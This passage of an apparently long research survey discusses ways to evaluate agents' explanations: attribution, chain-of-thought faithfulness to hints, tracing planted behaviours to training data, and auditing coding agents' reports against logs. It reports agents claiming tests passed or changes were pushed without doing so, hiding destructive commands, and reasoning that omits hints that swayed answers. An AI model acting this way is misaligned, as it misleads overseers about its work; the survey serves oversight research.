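Leave-one-out attribution starts from the whole history, removes component cᵢ, and measures how much the average log-probability of the action's tokens falls. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

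| Action to explain | Incremental, cause one step back | Incremental, cause further back | Leave-one-out, cause one step back | Leave-one-out, cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusing for safety | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |

The two perfect scores mean little, because there was almost nothing else to choose in those runs. In the other runs, leave-one-out did well when the cause came immediately before the action and much worse when anything came between them. Redundancy may explain the 12%. If an agent restates the user's request in its later steps, deleting the original request removes little information.

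Leave-one-out also keeps every later step as it was. If a false gust reading led a hypothetical drone to write "wind unsafe" in its memory, deleting the reading would leave the note in place. Rerunning the drone from that point without the reading would let the note change too, and so better estimate the reading's total effect.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. These were made by reading each run, with a language model helping to annotate and check it, rather than by rerunning the agent without the labelled step. Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some runs allow more than one plausible attribution. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a careful reading, which is weaker evidence of a cause than such a rerun would be.

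### Whether stated reasoning mentions what changed the answer

A well-established way to test the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and another team in 2025 found that hints can change answers without appearing in the reasoning.

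*CRoS* (2026) describes one way to calculate the score. The researchers take open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help and add hints that suggest wrong answers. They count the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer, which it is unlikely to reach by guessing. The score is the share of those cases in which another language model judges that the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Cases where the hint had no effect are excluded because there was no influence to report.

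The denominator can be a small and unusual part of the data. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the average rate at which hints changed answers ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% across 12 reasoning models. Two models' scores can therefore cover different sets of questions, and if hints rarely change a model's answers, its score comes from few cases.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Many recent models produce a working text, often called thinking tokens, before the answer that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), hints influenced the answer in 10,506 cases. The working text mentioned the hint in 87.9% of these cases, and the visible answer mentioned it in 32.9%. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared only in the working text. The count relied on keywords, so a mention may not be an admission that the hint influenced the answer. Still, an operator who reads only the final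 explanation would often miss a cue that an investigator with the working text could find.

Some researchers reply that leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) supports this by sampling the reasoning repeatedly and measuring how often at least one of k samples mentions the hint. For a hint attributed to a professor, this rate approached 90% for one small model with 16 samples but stayed below 50% for two others. For two other kinds of hint, more samples barely raised the rate. The researchers infer from this contrast that only some omissions are due to incomplete reporting.

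The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because an operator usually reads one explanation. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples would mention it 89% of the time, but a single sample would omit it 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can report the hint, but doesn't establish that it will when someone needs to know.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three properties that people in this dispute tend to mix up. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if the answer depends on it, and complete if nothing in the prompt affects the answer without passing through the reasoning. Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. For example, reasoning that omits a hint is incomplete, but the answer may still have depended on the steps it does contain.

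The same distinction applies to E. Reversing a cited flight can show that the drone's choice depended on it. To show that E's list is complete, the evaluator has to edit what E leaves out, including the older flights and the sensor readings, and find no important effect. An incomplete E can still help an operator, as long as it does not present its 28 flights as the whole explanation.

### Tracing a decision to training episodes

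A trained agent may keep no archive of its past episodes, so they affect it only through what it learned. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to trace a decision back to groups of training trajectories in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*. *TREX* (2026) justifies using whole trajectories on the grounds that a reinforcement-learning agent's decision usually results from a sequence of experiences rather than separate data points.

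Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, reimplemented the method, which has five steps:

1. A neural network encodes each trajectory as a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar encodings.
3. For each cluster, the program makes a dataset that contains everything except that cluster, and computes a summary of it.
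4. It trains a new agent on each of these datasets.
5. In the state under study, it compares the new agents' actions with the original agent's. It attributes the decision to one cluster, favouring a cluster whose removal changes the action while changing the overall data as little as possible.

In a simple grid world, an agent moves towards a goal while avoiding lava. In one cell, the original agent preferred to go right, a choice attributed to a cluster of eight trajectories in its training data. A new agent trained without those eight rated all four directions equally. Some of the eight never came near that cell. In a larger grid, attributed trajectories were mostly more than six cells away on average. A program that retrieves the most similar episodes could therefore miss the ones that influenced the agent's choice.

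The replication had the original code only for the grid world, so the team wrote the other tests from scratch and added two games, Breakout and Q\*Bert. It reached these verdicts:

| Claim | Grid world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah | Breakout | Q\*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the estimated value of the policy | Supported | Supported | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
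| Clusters match recognisable behaviours | Supported | Not supported | Not supported | Unclear | Unclear |
| Distant trajectories affect decisions | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| People can identify the attributed trajectories | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The missing code and training details could account for some of the failures. Even where the first claim held, it concerned the policy as a whole. In the submarine game Seaquest, removing one cluster lowered the estimated value from 3.57 to 2.01, the largest drop, but the method attributed no decisions to that cluster. The method attributed 60% of decisions to another cluster, whose removal changed the same share of actions but disturbed the data less. In the team's figures, two clusters also received 15% or more of the attributions although removing them changed no actions, which is hard to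 reconcile with the method.

For the last claim, the original researchers had tested 10 people, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested 20, all in the grid world. Each person saw four trajectories, two from the attributed cluster, and chose the one that best explained an action. About 72.5% of the choices were from the attributed cluster, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The team judged the sample too small to support the claim, and a larger study would still measure only plausibility.

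A trajectory can also contain several behaviours. The submarine may hunt, surface for oxygen and flee in one game, so attributing a move to the entire game is imprecise. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides trajectories into segments. A neural network converts sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes, and a clustering algorithm groups codes that are similar or often follow each other into behaviours. The method then trains a separate model to imitate each behaviour and attributes an action to the behaviour whose model predicts it most closely.

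This is more precise about what the agent was doing, but it changes the claim. Rishav and colleagues present the attribution as showing where the agent learned the action. Because the comparison removes nothing and does not retrain the main agent, it shows only that the action resembles the behaviour in that cluster. If the invented drone had learned to turn back from two separate groups of flights, both imitation models might predict the turn equally well, even if one group had taught it more.

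Retraining is more complicated when an agent collects its own data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask how the final agent would differ if it had not learned from a particular experience. One keeps all the later data fixed, while the other lets the altered agent collect new data. Suppose an early crash taught a drone to be careful in wind. If the drone were retrained on the same log without that crash, it would be slightly bolder. If the bolder drone then collected its own data, it might crash several more times and end up more cautious than the original.

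Rege gives a formal example in which the two effects have opposite signs, and proves that retraining on fixed logs cannot answer the second question in general. An answer is possible in a restricted class of problems if the agent influences later data only through its actions, the log gives the probability of each action, and the original agent sometimes took the actions that the altered agent would take. The team should record the action probabilities during training and state which question its attribution answers.

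### BehaviorTrace and the need for controls

Retraining an agent without each group of episodes in turn takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate each group's effect from gradients. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a training example makes to a model. An estimator compares that direction with the one that would make the behaviour under study more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether such estimates find the right examples, using a deliberately planted behaviour and a set of tests called BehaviorTrace.

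The language model had 1.5 billion parameters. Ten supervised examples first gave it a weak tendency to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". It then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote responses in groups of four and learned from how each response's reward compared with the others in its group. During the first 200 steps, a random half of responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The responses that received the bonus were the known cause.

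Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the rewarded responses lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three training runs with different random starts. Removing an equal number of random responses had no effect in any run. A team that traces its drone's training flights also needs to test the removal of random flights, because retraining on less data can change an agent whichever flights are missing.

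The main experiment also used three seeds. Precision in the table is the share of correct responses among those a method ranked highest. The separation score is the chance that a method ranks a response with the behaviour above one without it; guessing would score 0.5. Alignment is the cosine similarity between two gradients.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
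| Precision of the best targeted estimator | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Precision of gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Separation by gradient direction, fluency controlled | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Separation by gradient size, fluency controlled | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Alignment at the trigger word | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |

The targeted estimators scored more than four times chance, but a control that ranked training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best of them on two of the three seeds. The control scored well because a group whose four responses earn the same reward produces no update, and the bonus made rewards within a group differ. Large gradients therefore marked the steps where the model was learning something. Among those steps, every method was within about 0.03 of chance, because all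 responses in a step shared one recorded gradient and no method could tell them apart.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. By this point, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's words, identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method in the same sample. With fluency controlled, gradient size separated the responses on seed 0, direction did on seed 1, and both did on seed 2, so the conclusion from a single run would have depended on the seed. On new responses from the same seed-1 model, the direction score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is consistent with guessing.

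Another baseline, from *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), attributes an agent's behaviour to its recent training experience. In BehaviorTrace, it had a precision of zero because it selected only late responses, and all the rewarded ones came early.

The one signal that held on all three seeds was at the trigger word itself, where the gradient aligned with a target built from the word's occurrences in the model's own responses. A target made by putting the word at the start of a reply gave alignments of −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Over a whole response, the other tokens obscured the few that carried the behaviour. Nautiyal presents this only as a lead for finer attribution, since the behaviour was a single planted word that a text search could find almost as easily. A habit such as turning back too early may have no such marker.

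The tests on separate responses also had to use newly generated text, because the training logs held only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into the original text. If the hypothetical drone learns from its flights, the team has to keep the full records for as long as someone may want to trace a decision back to them.

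## Measuring transparency against the agent's log

An explanation can cite real causes and still leave out most of the agent's log. Even if the flights in E affected the invented drone's turn, an operator who reads E may not learn that the drone also checked a battery rule or considered landing nearby. An evaluator measures how much an explanation discloses by comparing its claims with the log.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

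The evaluator first divides the explanation into claims small enough to check one at a time. Action claims are about what the agent did, such as reading a sensor or editing a file. Outcome claims are about the result, such as a flight ending safely or a program's tests passing. Some explanations also contain claims that the agent did not do something, which hold if no log entry shows that it did.

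To check a claim about an action, the evaluator looks for the log entry of that action, but for a claim about an outcome, the evaluator looks for the check that established the outcome, because an agent can carry out an action without achieving anything. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that turns a recorded agent session into a graph. One type of link in the graph connects a change to the test that checked it, and another connects evidence to the claim it supports. A fixed program extracts the records, but a language model draws the links, so Kim and colleagues treat the records as evidence and the links as interpretation.

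The check must also cover the finished work. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their recorded actions. When the task was to create something new, the records contradicted six reports. In four of the six, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. Across two kinds of task, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion.

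Evidence should come from the environment, not from the agent's own text. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, explain an agent's run by tracking whether it met each requirement of its task. They count a requirement as met only if they can point to where the record shows it. They also separate the agent's statements from its tools' output, and use a distinct label for requirements that rest only on the agent's statements.

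R, the drone's one-line rationale that the wind made the leg unsafe, contains three claims. The first, that there was wind, matches a gust reading of 9 m/s. The second, that the leg was unsafe, is unresolved because the drone never flew the rest of it. To test the third, that the wind caused the turn, the evaluator must edit the reading and rerun the decision. E contains an action claim and an outcome claim for each cited flight, and the evaluator checks both against the archive.

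### Support, omission and recoverability

Support is the share of resolved claims that the record confirms:

Support = supported claims / (supported claims + unsupported claims).

The evaluator computes it separately for action and outcome claims and reports the number of unresolved claims beside it. A text with a single true claim has perfect support, so the evaluator also needs omission, the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. If L is the log and M is the set of entries in it that match at least one claim, then

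Omission = 1 − |M| / |L|.

Recoverability measures how well someone could rebuild the log from the text alone. A stand-in reader receives only the explanation and lists the entries it expects the log to contain. If the reader lists g entries and c of them are correct, the score is

F1 = 2c / (g + |L|),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls when the reader misses entries or invents them. The reader may also guess correctly from general knowledge, since anyone would expect a drone to read its battery level. The evaluator should therefore also test the reader with no text and with an explanation of a different flight.

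### What coding agents leave out of their reports

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) applied these measures to 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, which are the commands an agent uses to read files, edit them or run programs. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. A language model extracted the claims from these reports, of which 62.7% were about actions, 32.0% about outcomes, and 5.3% about things the agent had not done. If a claim named a file or command, a rule matched it to the first log entry that contained the name. A language model judged the claims that the rules could not match.

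Mean omission was 0.906 in the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, so an average report referred to about one action in eleven. To measure recoverability, the study had a model read each report and list the types of action it implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. The mean F1 was 0.202 over 5,289 sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions, but F1 combines precision and recall, so it does not measure the share of actions recovered. The score also ignored order and detail, so the model got credit for listing an edit without identifying which file the agent had edited. The study had no control in which the model predicted the actions without a report.

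The lengths of the sessions and reports explain much of both results. The median session had 59 actions, the median report had four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. With those numbers, omission cannot be lower than 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, and a correct list of four actions has an F1 of only 0.13. A claim to have updated twelve files would count as a reference to one edit. A session can also include several requests, and the last message may describe only the work on the final one. The study is good evidence that reports are short, but the average does not show whether they leave out anything important.

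Omission is also only weakly related to the quality of the work. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. This difference was statistically significant but too small to identify bad sessions.

### Reports that lean toward the plan

Many of the agents had written a plan before they acted, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could ask whether a report follows the plan or the log when the two differ. They converted the plan P, the log L and the report T into ordered lists of action types. LCS(A, B) is the length of the longest list whose items appear in the same order in both A and B, with gaps allowed. They then defined

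Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Repair = LCS(T, P) / |T| − LCS(T, L) / |T|.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but doesn't run the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 0.33. The plan contains both reported steps and the log contains only one, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

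Across 2,327 sessions, repair averaged 0.105, with a median of zero, and was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. They leaned toward it more as divergence increased (rank correlation 0.55), and this correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three lists.

The measure is coarse because, with four claims, each of the two fractions in the repair formula can take only five values, and the actions fall into only six types. An alternative index that divides by the combined length of the two lists was positive in 73.1% of sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich prefer the first version because the alternative gives a short report a low score against a long log, whatever the report contains.

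The formulas also create part of the correlation between divergence and repair. When divergence is zero, the log contains every planned step in order. Any sequence that the report shares with the plan must then also be in the log, so repair cannot be positive. As divergence grows, higher repair values become possible. Someone could measure this effect by replacing each report with one from another session and recomputing the correlation. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how strongly agents rewrite their accounts of their work to fit the plan.

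### A model judge that favoured the agent

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested the language model that had judged the harder claims. They took 99 of the claims it had judged and, with its verdicts hidden, decided by hand whether any action in the log supported each one.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

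The model and the hand coding agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the hand coding 36%, which gives a pₑ of 0.45 and a kappa of 0.185. The paper's 95% interval is 0.109 to 0.262. The standard large-sample formula gives a wider interval for these counts, about 0.03 to 0.34, but agreement is poor throughout that range. The errors mostly favoured the agent, since the model accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected and rejected only seven that the hand coding accepted.

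The paper gives examples of agents reporting outcomes without taking the actions that would have produced them. One agent reported, "All tests pass." Its log showed it reading files and searching the test files, but never running a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained no push command.

After this failure, the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They kept the omission result, arguing that a lenient judge could only add matches, which would lower the measured omission rate. But the limit of one action per claim raises the measured rate, so the true rate could be below 0.906.

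*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* had more success with a model as judge. Its researchers labelled 435 reports from the same collection by hand and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. When they gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common reporting faults to check for, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93% over 2,356 claims. The same model scored 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. I calculate from the table above that the failed judge would score about 56%, although its 99 claims were ones that simple rules could not place.

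The researchers also left unresolved claims out of the scoring, and the better judge still missed 13% of the unfaithful claims. Anyone who uses a model for this step should check it against hand-coded claims from their own logs.

Some disagreements arise because the annotators and the model apply different standards of evidence. In one of the 435 reports, an agent claimed that installing a package had generated a file. The annotators accepted this because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the model flagged it because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The evaluator should decide what evidence a claim needs before scoring.

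Fixed rules can detect a few serious faults without a judge. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts the runs in which a coding agent claims that tests pass without having run any, executes a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and reports almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, but most of the agents tested never did.

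### Weighting omission by relevance

A report that mentioned all 59 actions in a typical session would be as long as the log, so it would save the developer no reading. A report should instead mention the actions that matter for the reader's decision, but a plain omission rate counts every action equally. In the 5,851 sessions, only 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Reports could leave out all of these with almost no effect on the average omission rate.

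People can agree on which log entries matter. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs by web-browsing agents, marking those that someone would need to verify the agent's answer. They marked 25% of the steps, about 3 of the 12 in an average run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.803. The tasks had verifiable answers, and people may find it harder to agree on which entries matter when the agent had to weigh one risk against another.

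If w(a) is the weight of log entry a, then

Weighted omission = 1 − (total weight of the entries in M) / (total weight of the entries in L).

The evaluator should set the weights before reading the explanation. They can come from labelling of this kind or from causal tests, and the two may differ. For example, a fault warning that the drone ignored had no effect on its decision, but an operator would want to know about it.

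In the invented drone case, suppose a rule fixed in advance selects 12 relevant log entries from before the turn. E matches past flights on battery, wind and flight software, so it refers to the log entries for those three factors and to the retrieval of the flights.

| Log entry | Weight | In R | In E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust reading | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Battery level | 3 | No | Yes |
| Retrieval of past flights | 3 | No | Yes |
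| Distance to base | 3 | No | No |
| Battery-reserve check | 3 | No | No |
| Score for turning back | 3 | No | No |
| Score for carrying on | 3 | No | No |
| Score for landing nearby | 1 | No | No |
| Flight software version | 1 | No | Yes |
| Air temperature | 1 | No | No |
| Payload | 1 | No | No |
| Radio signal strength | 1 | No | No |

R mentions 1 of the 12 log entries, so its omission is 11/12, or 0.92. E mentions 4, so its omission is 8/12, or 0.67. A reader who listed exactly the entries each text mentions would get an F1 of 0.15 with R and 0.50 with E. Weighted omission is 0.88 for R and 0.62 for E.

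The weights matter when the team decides what to add to E. Adding the four missing entries of weight 1 would lower plain omission to 0.33, while adding the three major entries (the battery-reserve check and the scores for turning back and carrying on) would lower it only to 0.42. The order reverses for weighted omission, which would be 0.46 after adding the four minor entries and 0.27 after adding the three major ones. The evaluator should also list the missing entries, because a single score can hide a serious gap. For example, if the battery-reserve check triggered the turn, the cause is missing from both R and E.

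### A checklist that needs no participants

Omission applies to one explanation at a time, but a published standard can be used to assess the whole system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard, which rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The engineering association IEEE has since ratified it, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). At each level, an assessor decides only whether the required feature is demonstrably present. The draft's levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots, are roughly as follows.

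| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
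| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each investigator level includes the levels below it, but the user levels do not. A drone that provided either R or E on request would have the function required for user level 3, because that level doesn't specify how much an explanation must contain. But the draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, so an R that misstated the cause should not qualify. An assessor would need a causal test to detect the misstatement. Neither R nor E would reach user level 4, which requires answers about situations that have not happened.

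The standard leaves the choice of level to a risk assessment, and Winfield and colleagues suggest that safety-critical systems will generally need higher levels. They also count it as an unsolved problem that explanations can make people overconfident in a system.

### When people read the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this overconfidence in three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed for each kind of summary, so the comparison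 is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the agent's trace, its step-by-step record. They compared it with an ordinary display of the trace. Accuracy was higher with the new interface, rising from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48). Average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 4.17 to 4.60. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82.

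These figures are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% intervals for the overall changes in accuracy and confidence both include zero, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes it. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, taking about 230 seconds compared with 271 without it.

The interface's design may have contributed to the false confidence. It showed a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's trace indicated that the agent had met it, even if the trace was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks reassured people. An omission score could not have detected the problem, because both displays contained the full trace. Similarly, adding the battery-reserve check and the two scores to the invented E would make it more transparent, but might only make an operator more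 confident about accepting a bad turn.

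## Measuring comprehension by prediction

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies this standard to language models that explain themselves, treating an explanation as useful if it helps an outsider predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In its example, a model claims to refuse a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but if the claim is true, a reader knows when the model will refuse too much or too little. Prediction therefore measures how well a reader knows an agent, whether or not the agent behaves well.

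An accurate prediction is little evidence for an explanation if the reader could have made it anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) handles this with two phases. A predictor P receives the original input x, the model's answer y and a changed input x′, first without the explanation e and then with it:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)  and  ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

The evaluator runs the model on x′ to get the true answer, then compares the accuracy of the two predictions over many inputs. In the invented drone case, x could be a 38% battery in rising wind, y the turn, and x′ the same wind with a 60% battery. Running the drone's software in a simulator gives the true answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

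### What to ask the reader to predict

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes several prediction tasks about agents. The tasks are intended for people, but a stand-in reader can do most of them. The main danger is answer leakage, where the explanation contains the answer and the reader can copy it without understanding anything.

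In a next-action test, the reader sees a situation and an explanation and picks the agent's action from a list. Scoring is easy, but the answer may be easy to guess, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. Any explanation that names the action reveals the answer, as R does if it begins "I turned back because". Deleting those words would remove something an operator needs, so it is better to leave the explanation whole and ask about a different situation. If that situation comes from the archive, E can also reveal the answer, because it might cite the same flight or one from the same afternoon. The program should therefore exclude all flights from the test day before it compiles E.

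In a goal prediction task, the reader must identify what the agent is trying to achieve overall. Developers train several copies of the agent with different rewards, so the right answer is known for each. Gyevnar and Towers use a soldier in a small grid world, whose possible goals include protecting a villager, only killing skeletons, and dying as soon as possible. The odd goals matter because a reader who assumes that agents are sensible will get them wrong. An explanation that states the purpose or quotes the reward reveals the answer, so the evaluator has to remove such statements from every copy's explanations. Training the copies takes the most effort.

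The **sub-goal** is what the agent is trying to achieve in the next few steps, such as reaching a closer landing site. An explanation can include the next action and the final goal, because neither reveals the sub-goal. A printed plan does reveal it, but the evaluator can then ask about a stage after the last one the plan covers. However, researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and may have to label the situations by hand.

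The reader predicts what the agent would do after a stated change in the situation, or finds a change that would make it act differently. Checking that a proposed change is the smallest one that works takes a lot of computing. A counterfactual explanation such as "the drone would have carried on above 50% battery" already answers a question about higher battery levels, so the evaluator should ask about changes that the explanation does not mention, such as weaker wind at the same battery level.

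In a fault-detection test, the evaluator plants a fault in half of the test cases, such as a wind sensor that reads 4 m/s too high, and the reader judges from the explanations which drones are faulty. An error code in an explanation would reveal the answer, as would a difference in layout between faulty and working drones. The evaluator therefore gives the program that writes the explanations no information about the fault and uses one template throughout. The reader needs explanations of several decisions by each drone, since a single high reading could be a real gust.

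Some leaks are too subtle to spot by eye. The evaluator can look for them by training a simple text classifier on the explanations without the new situations. If this classifier predicts the answers better than one that receives only the agent's original action, the wording probably contains clues to the answers.

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing people's answers, which is easy to do but gives very noisy measurements. A program's running time cannot replace a person's response time, so an offline test cannot detect that E takes an operator too long to read.

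### Training a predictor in place of a person

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed a general version of such tests, which they call SimEvals. They meant it for deciding which explanations deserve a study with people, not for replacing the study. It works as follows:

1. Choose the use and define the right answer. If the task is to predict a model's output, the right answer is that output. If the task is to detect a fault, it is whether the researchers planted one.
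2. Build examples that contain exactly what a person would receive, such as a data point and its explanation, and pair each with the right answer.
3. Train a separate predictor for each kind of explanation. This corresponds to the practice round of a human study, where people answer questions and learn whether they were right.
4. Test each predictor on examples it has not seen. If accuracy is clearly higher with one explanation than with another, that explanation contains more information that helps with the task.

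Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In the first, the predictor had to reproduce a model's output, and they compared its results with people's results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. In the second, it had to say whether the output would rise if a given feature rose. In the third, it had to detect faulty training data, in which 10% of high earners had their real age replaced with the average age of 38. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 people, 20 per condition. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

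Anchors in the table are explanations written as if-then rules. A GAM (generalized additive model) adds up a separate effect for each feature, so those effects can serve as its explanation. The ranges for people are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Trained predictor | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
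| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Faulty training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | Model's prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

On every task, the explanations that clearly improved the predictor's performance the most also helped people most. The best explanation depended on the task. LIME was by far the best for judging the effect of a feature but much worse than SHAP and GAM for detecting faulty data.

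Small differences between predictors did not carry over to people. SHAP made the predictor 4.6 percentage points more accurate about a feature's effect than no explanation did, but people with SHAP scored 7 points lower than people without it. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences between predictors. The human results also support the method least on the first task, where the intervals overlap. Three tasks and groups of 20 are limited evidence that the method would work for an agent, especially since none of the tasks involved a sequence of actions.

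### Why failure and success mean different things

If a trained predictor predicts the hypothetical drone's behavior no better with E than without it, and the test was fair, then E either lacks the information or contains it in a form that is hard to extract. A fair test needs enough training examples, a predictor suited to the data, and an encoding that keeps the relevant details of each flight. The evaluator can check all three at once by adding a plain statement of the drone's real battery rule to E. If accuracy still does not rise, the problem is the predictor or the encoding.

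In the faulty-data task, the predictor was right 63.2% of the time when given SHAP explanations of a single data point, 84% with 10 data points and 99.8% with 100. Chen and colleagues concluded that a few cases do not contain enough signal to reveal the fault, so they showed people 1,000 at once, summarised in scatter plots. Without the simulation, they might have run a study that showed people too few cases for anyone to succeed.

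Even if E doesn't improve a predictor's accuracy, it may still help a person who has knowledge that the predictor lacks. For example, an operator who knows that a certain battery loses power in the cold could learn something from the temperatures in E that the predictor would miss.

When the predictor succeeds, we learn less about people. It detected faulty data perfectly with both SHAP and GAM, yet people using the same explanations were right only about two-thirds of the time. When participants used LIME to judge the effect of a feature, their results varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many people, but not all, had learned to use it. A predictor can reliably compare a thousand rows of numbers, and it can exploit regularities that no operator would look for, such as the number of digits in E's wind readings. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the explanations contain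 the information, but people may use much less of it.

### When language models explain themselves

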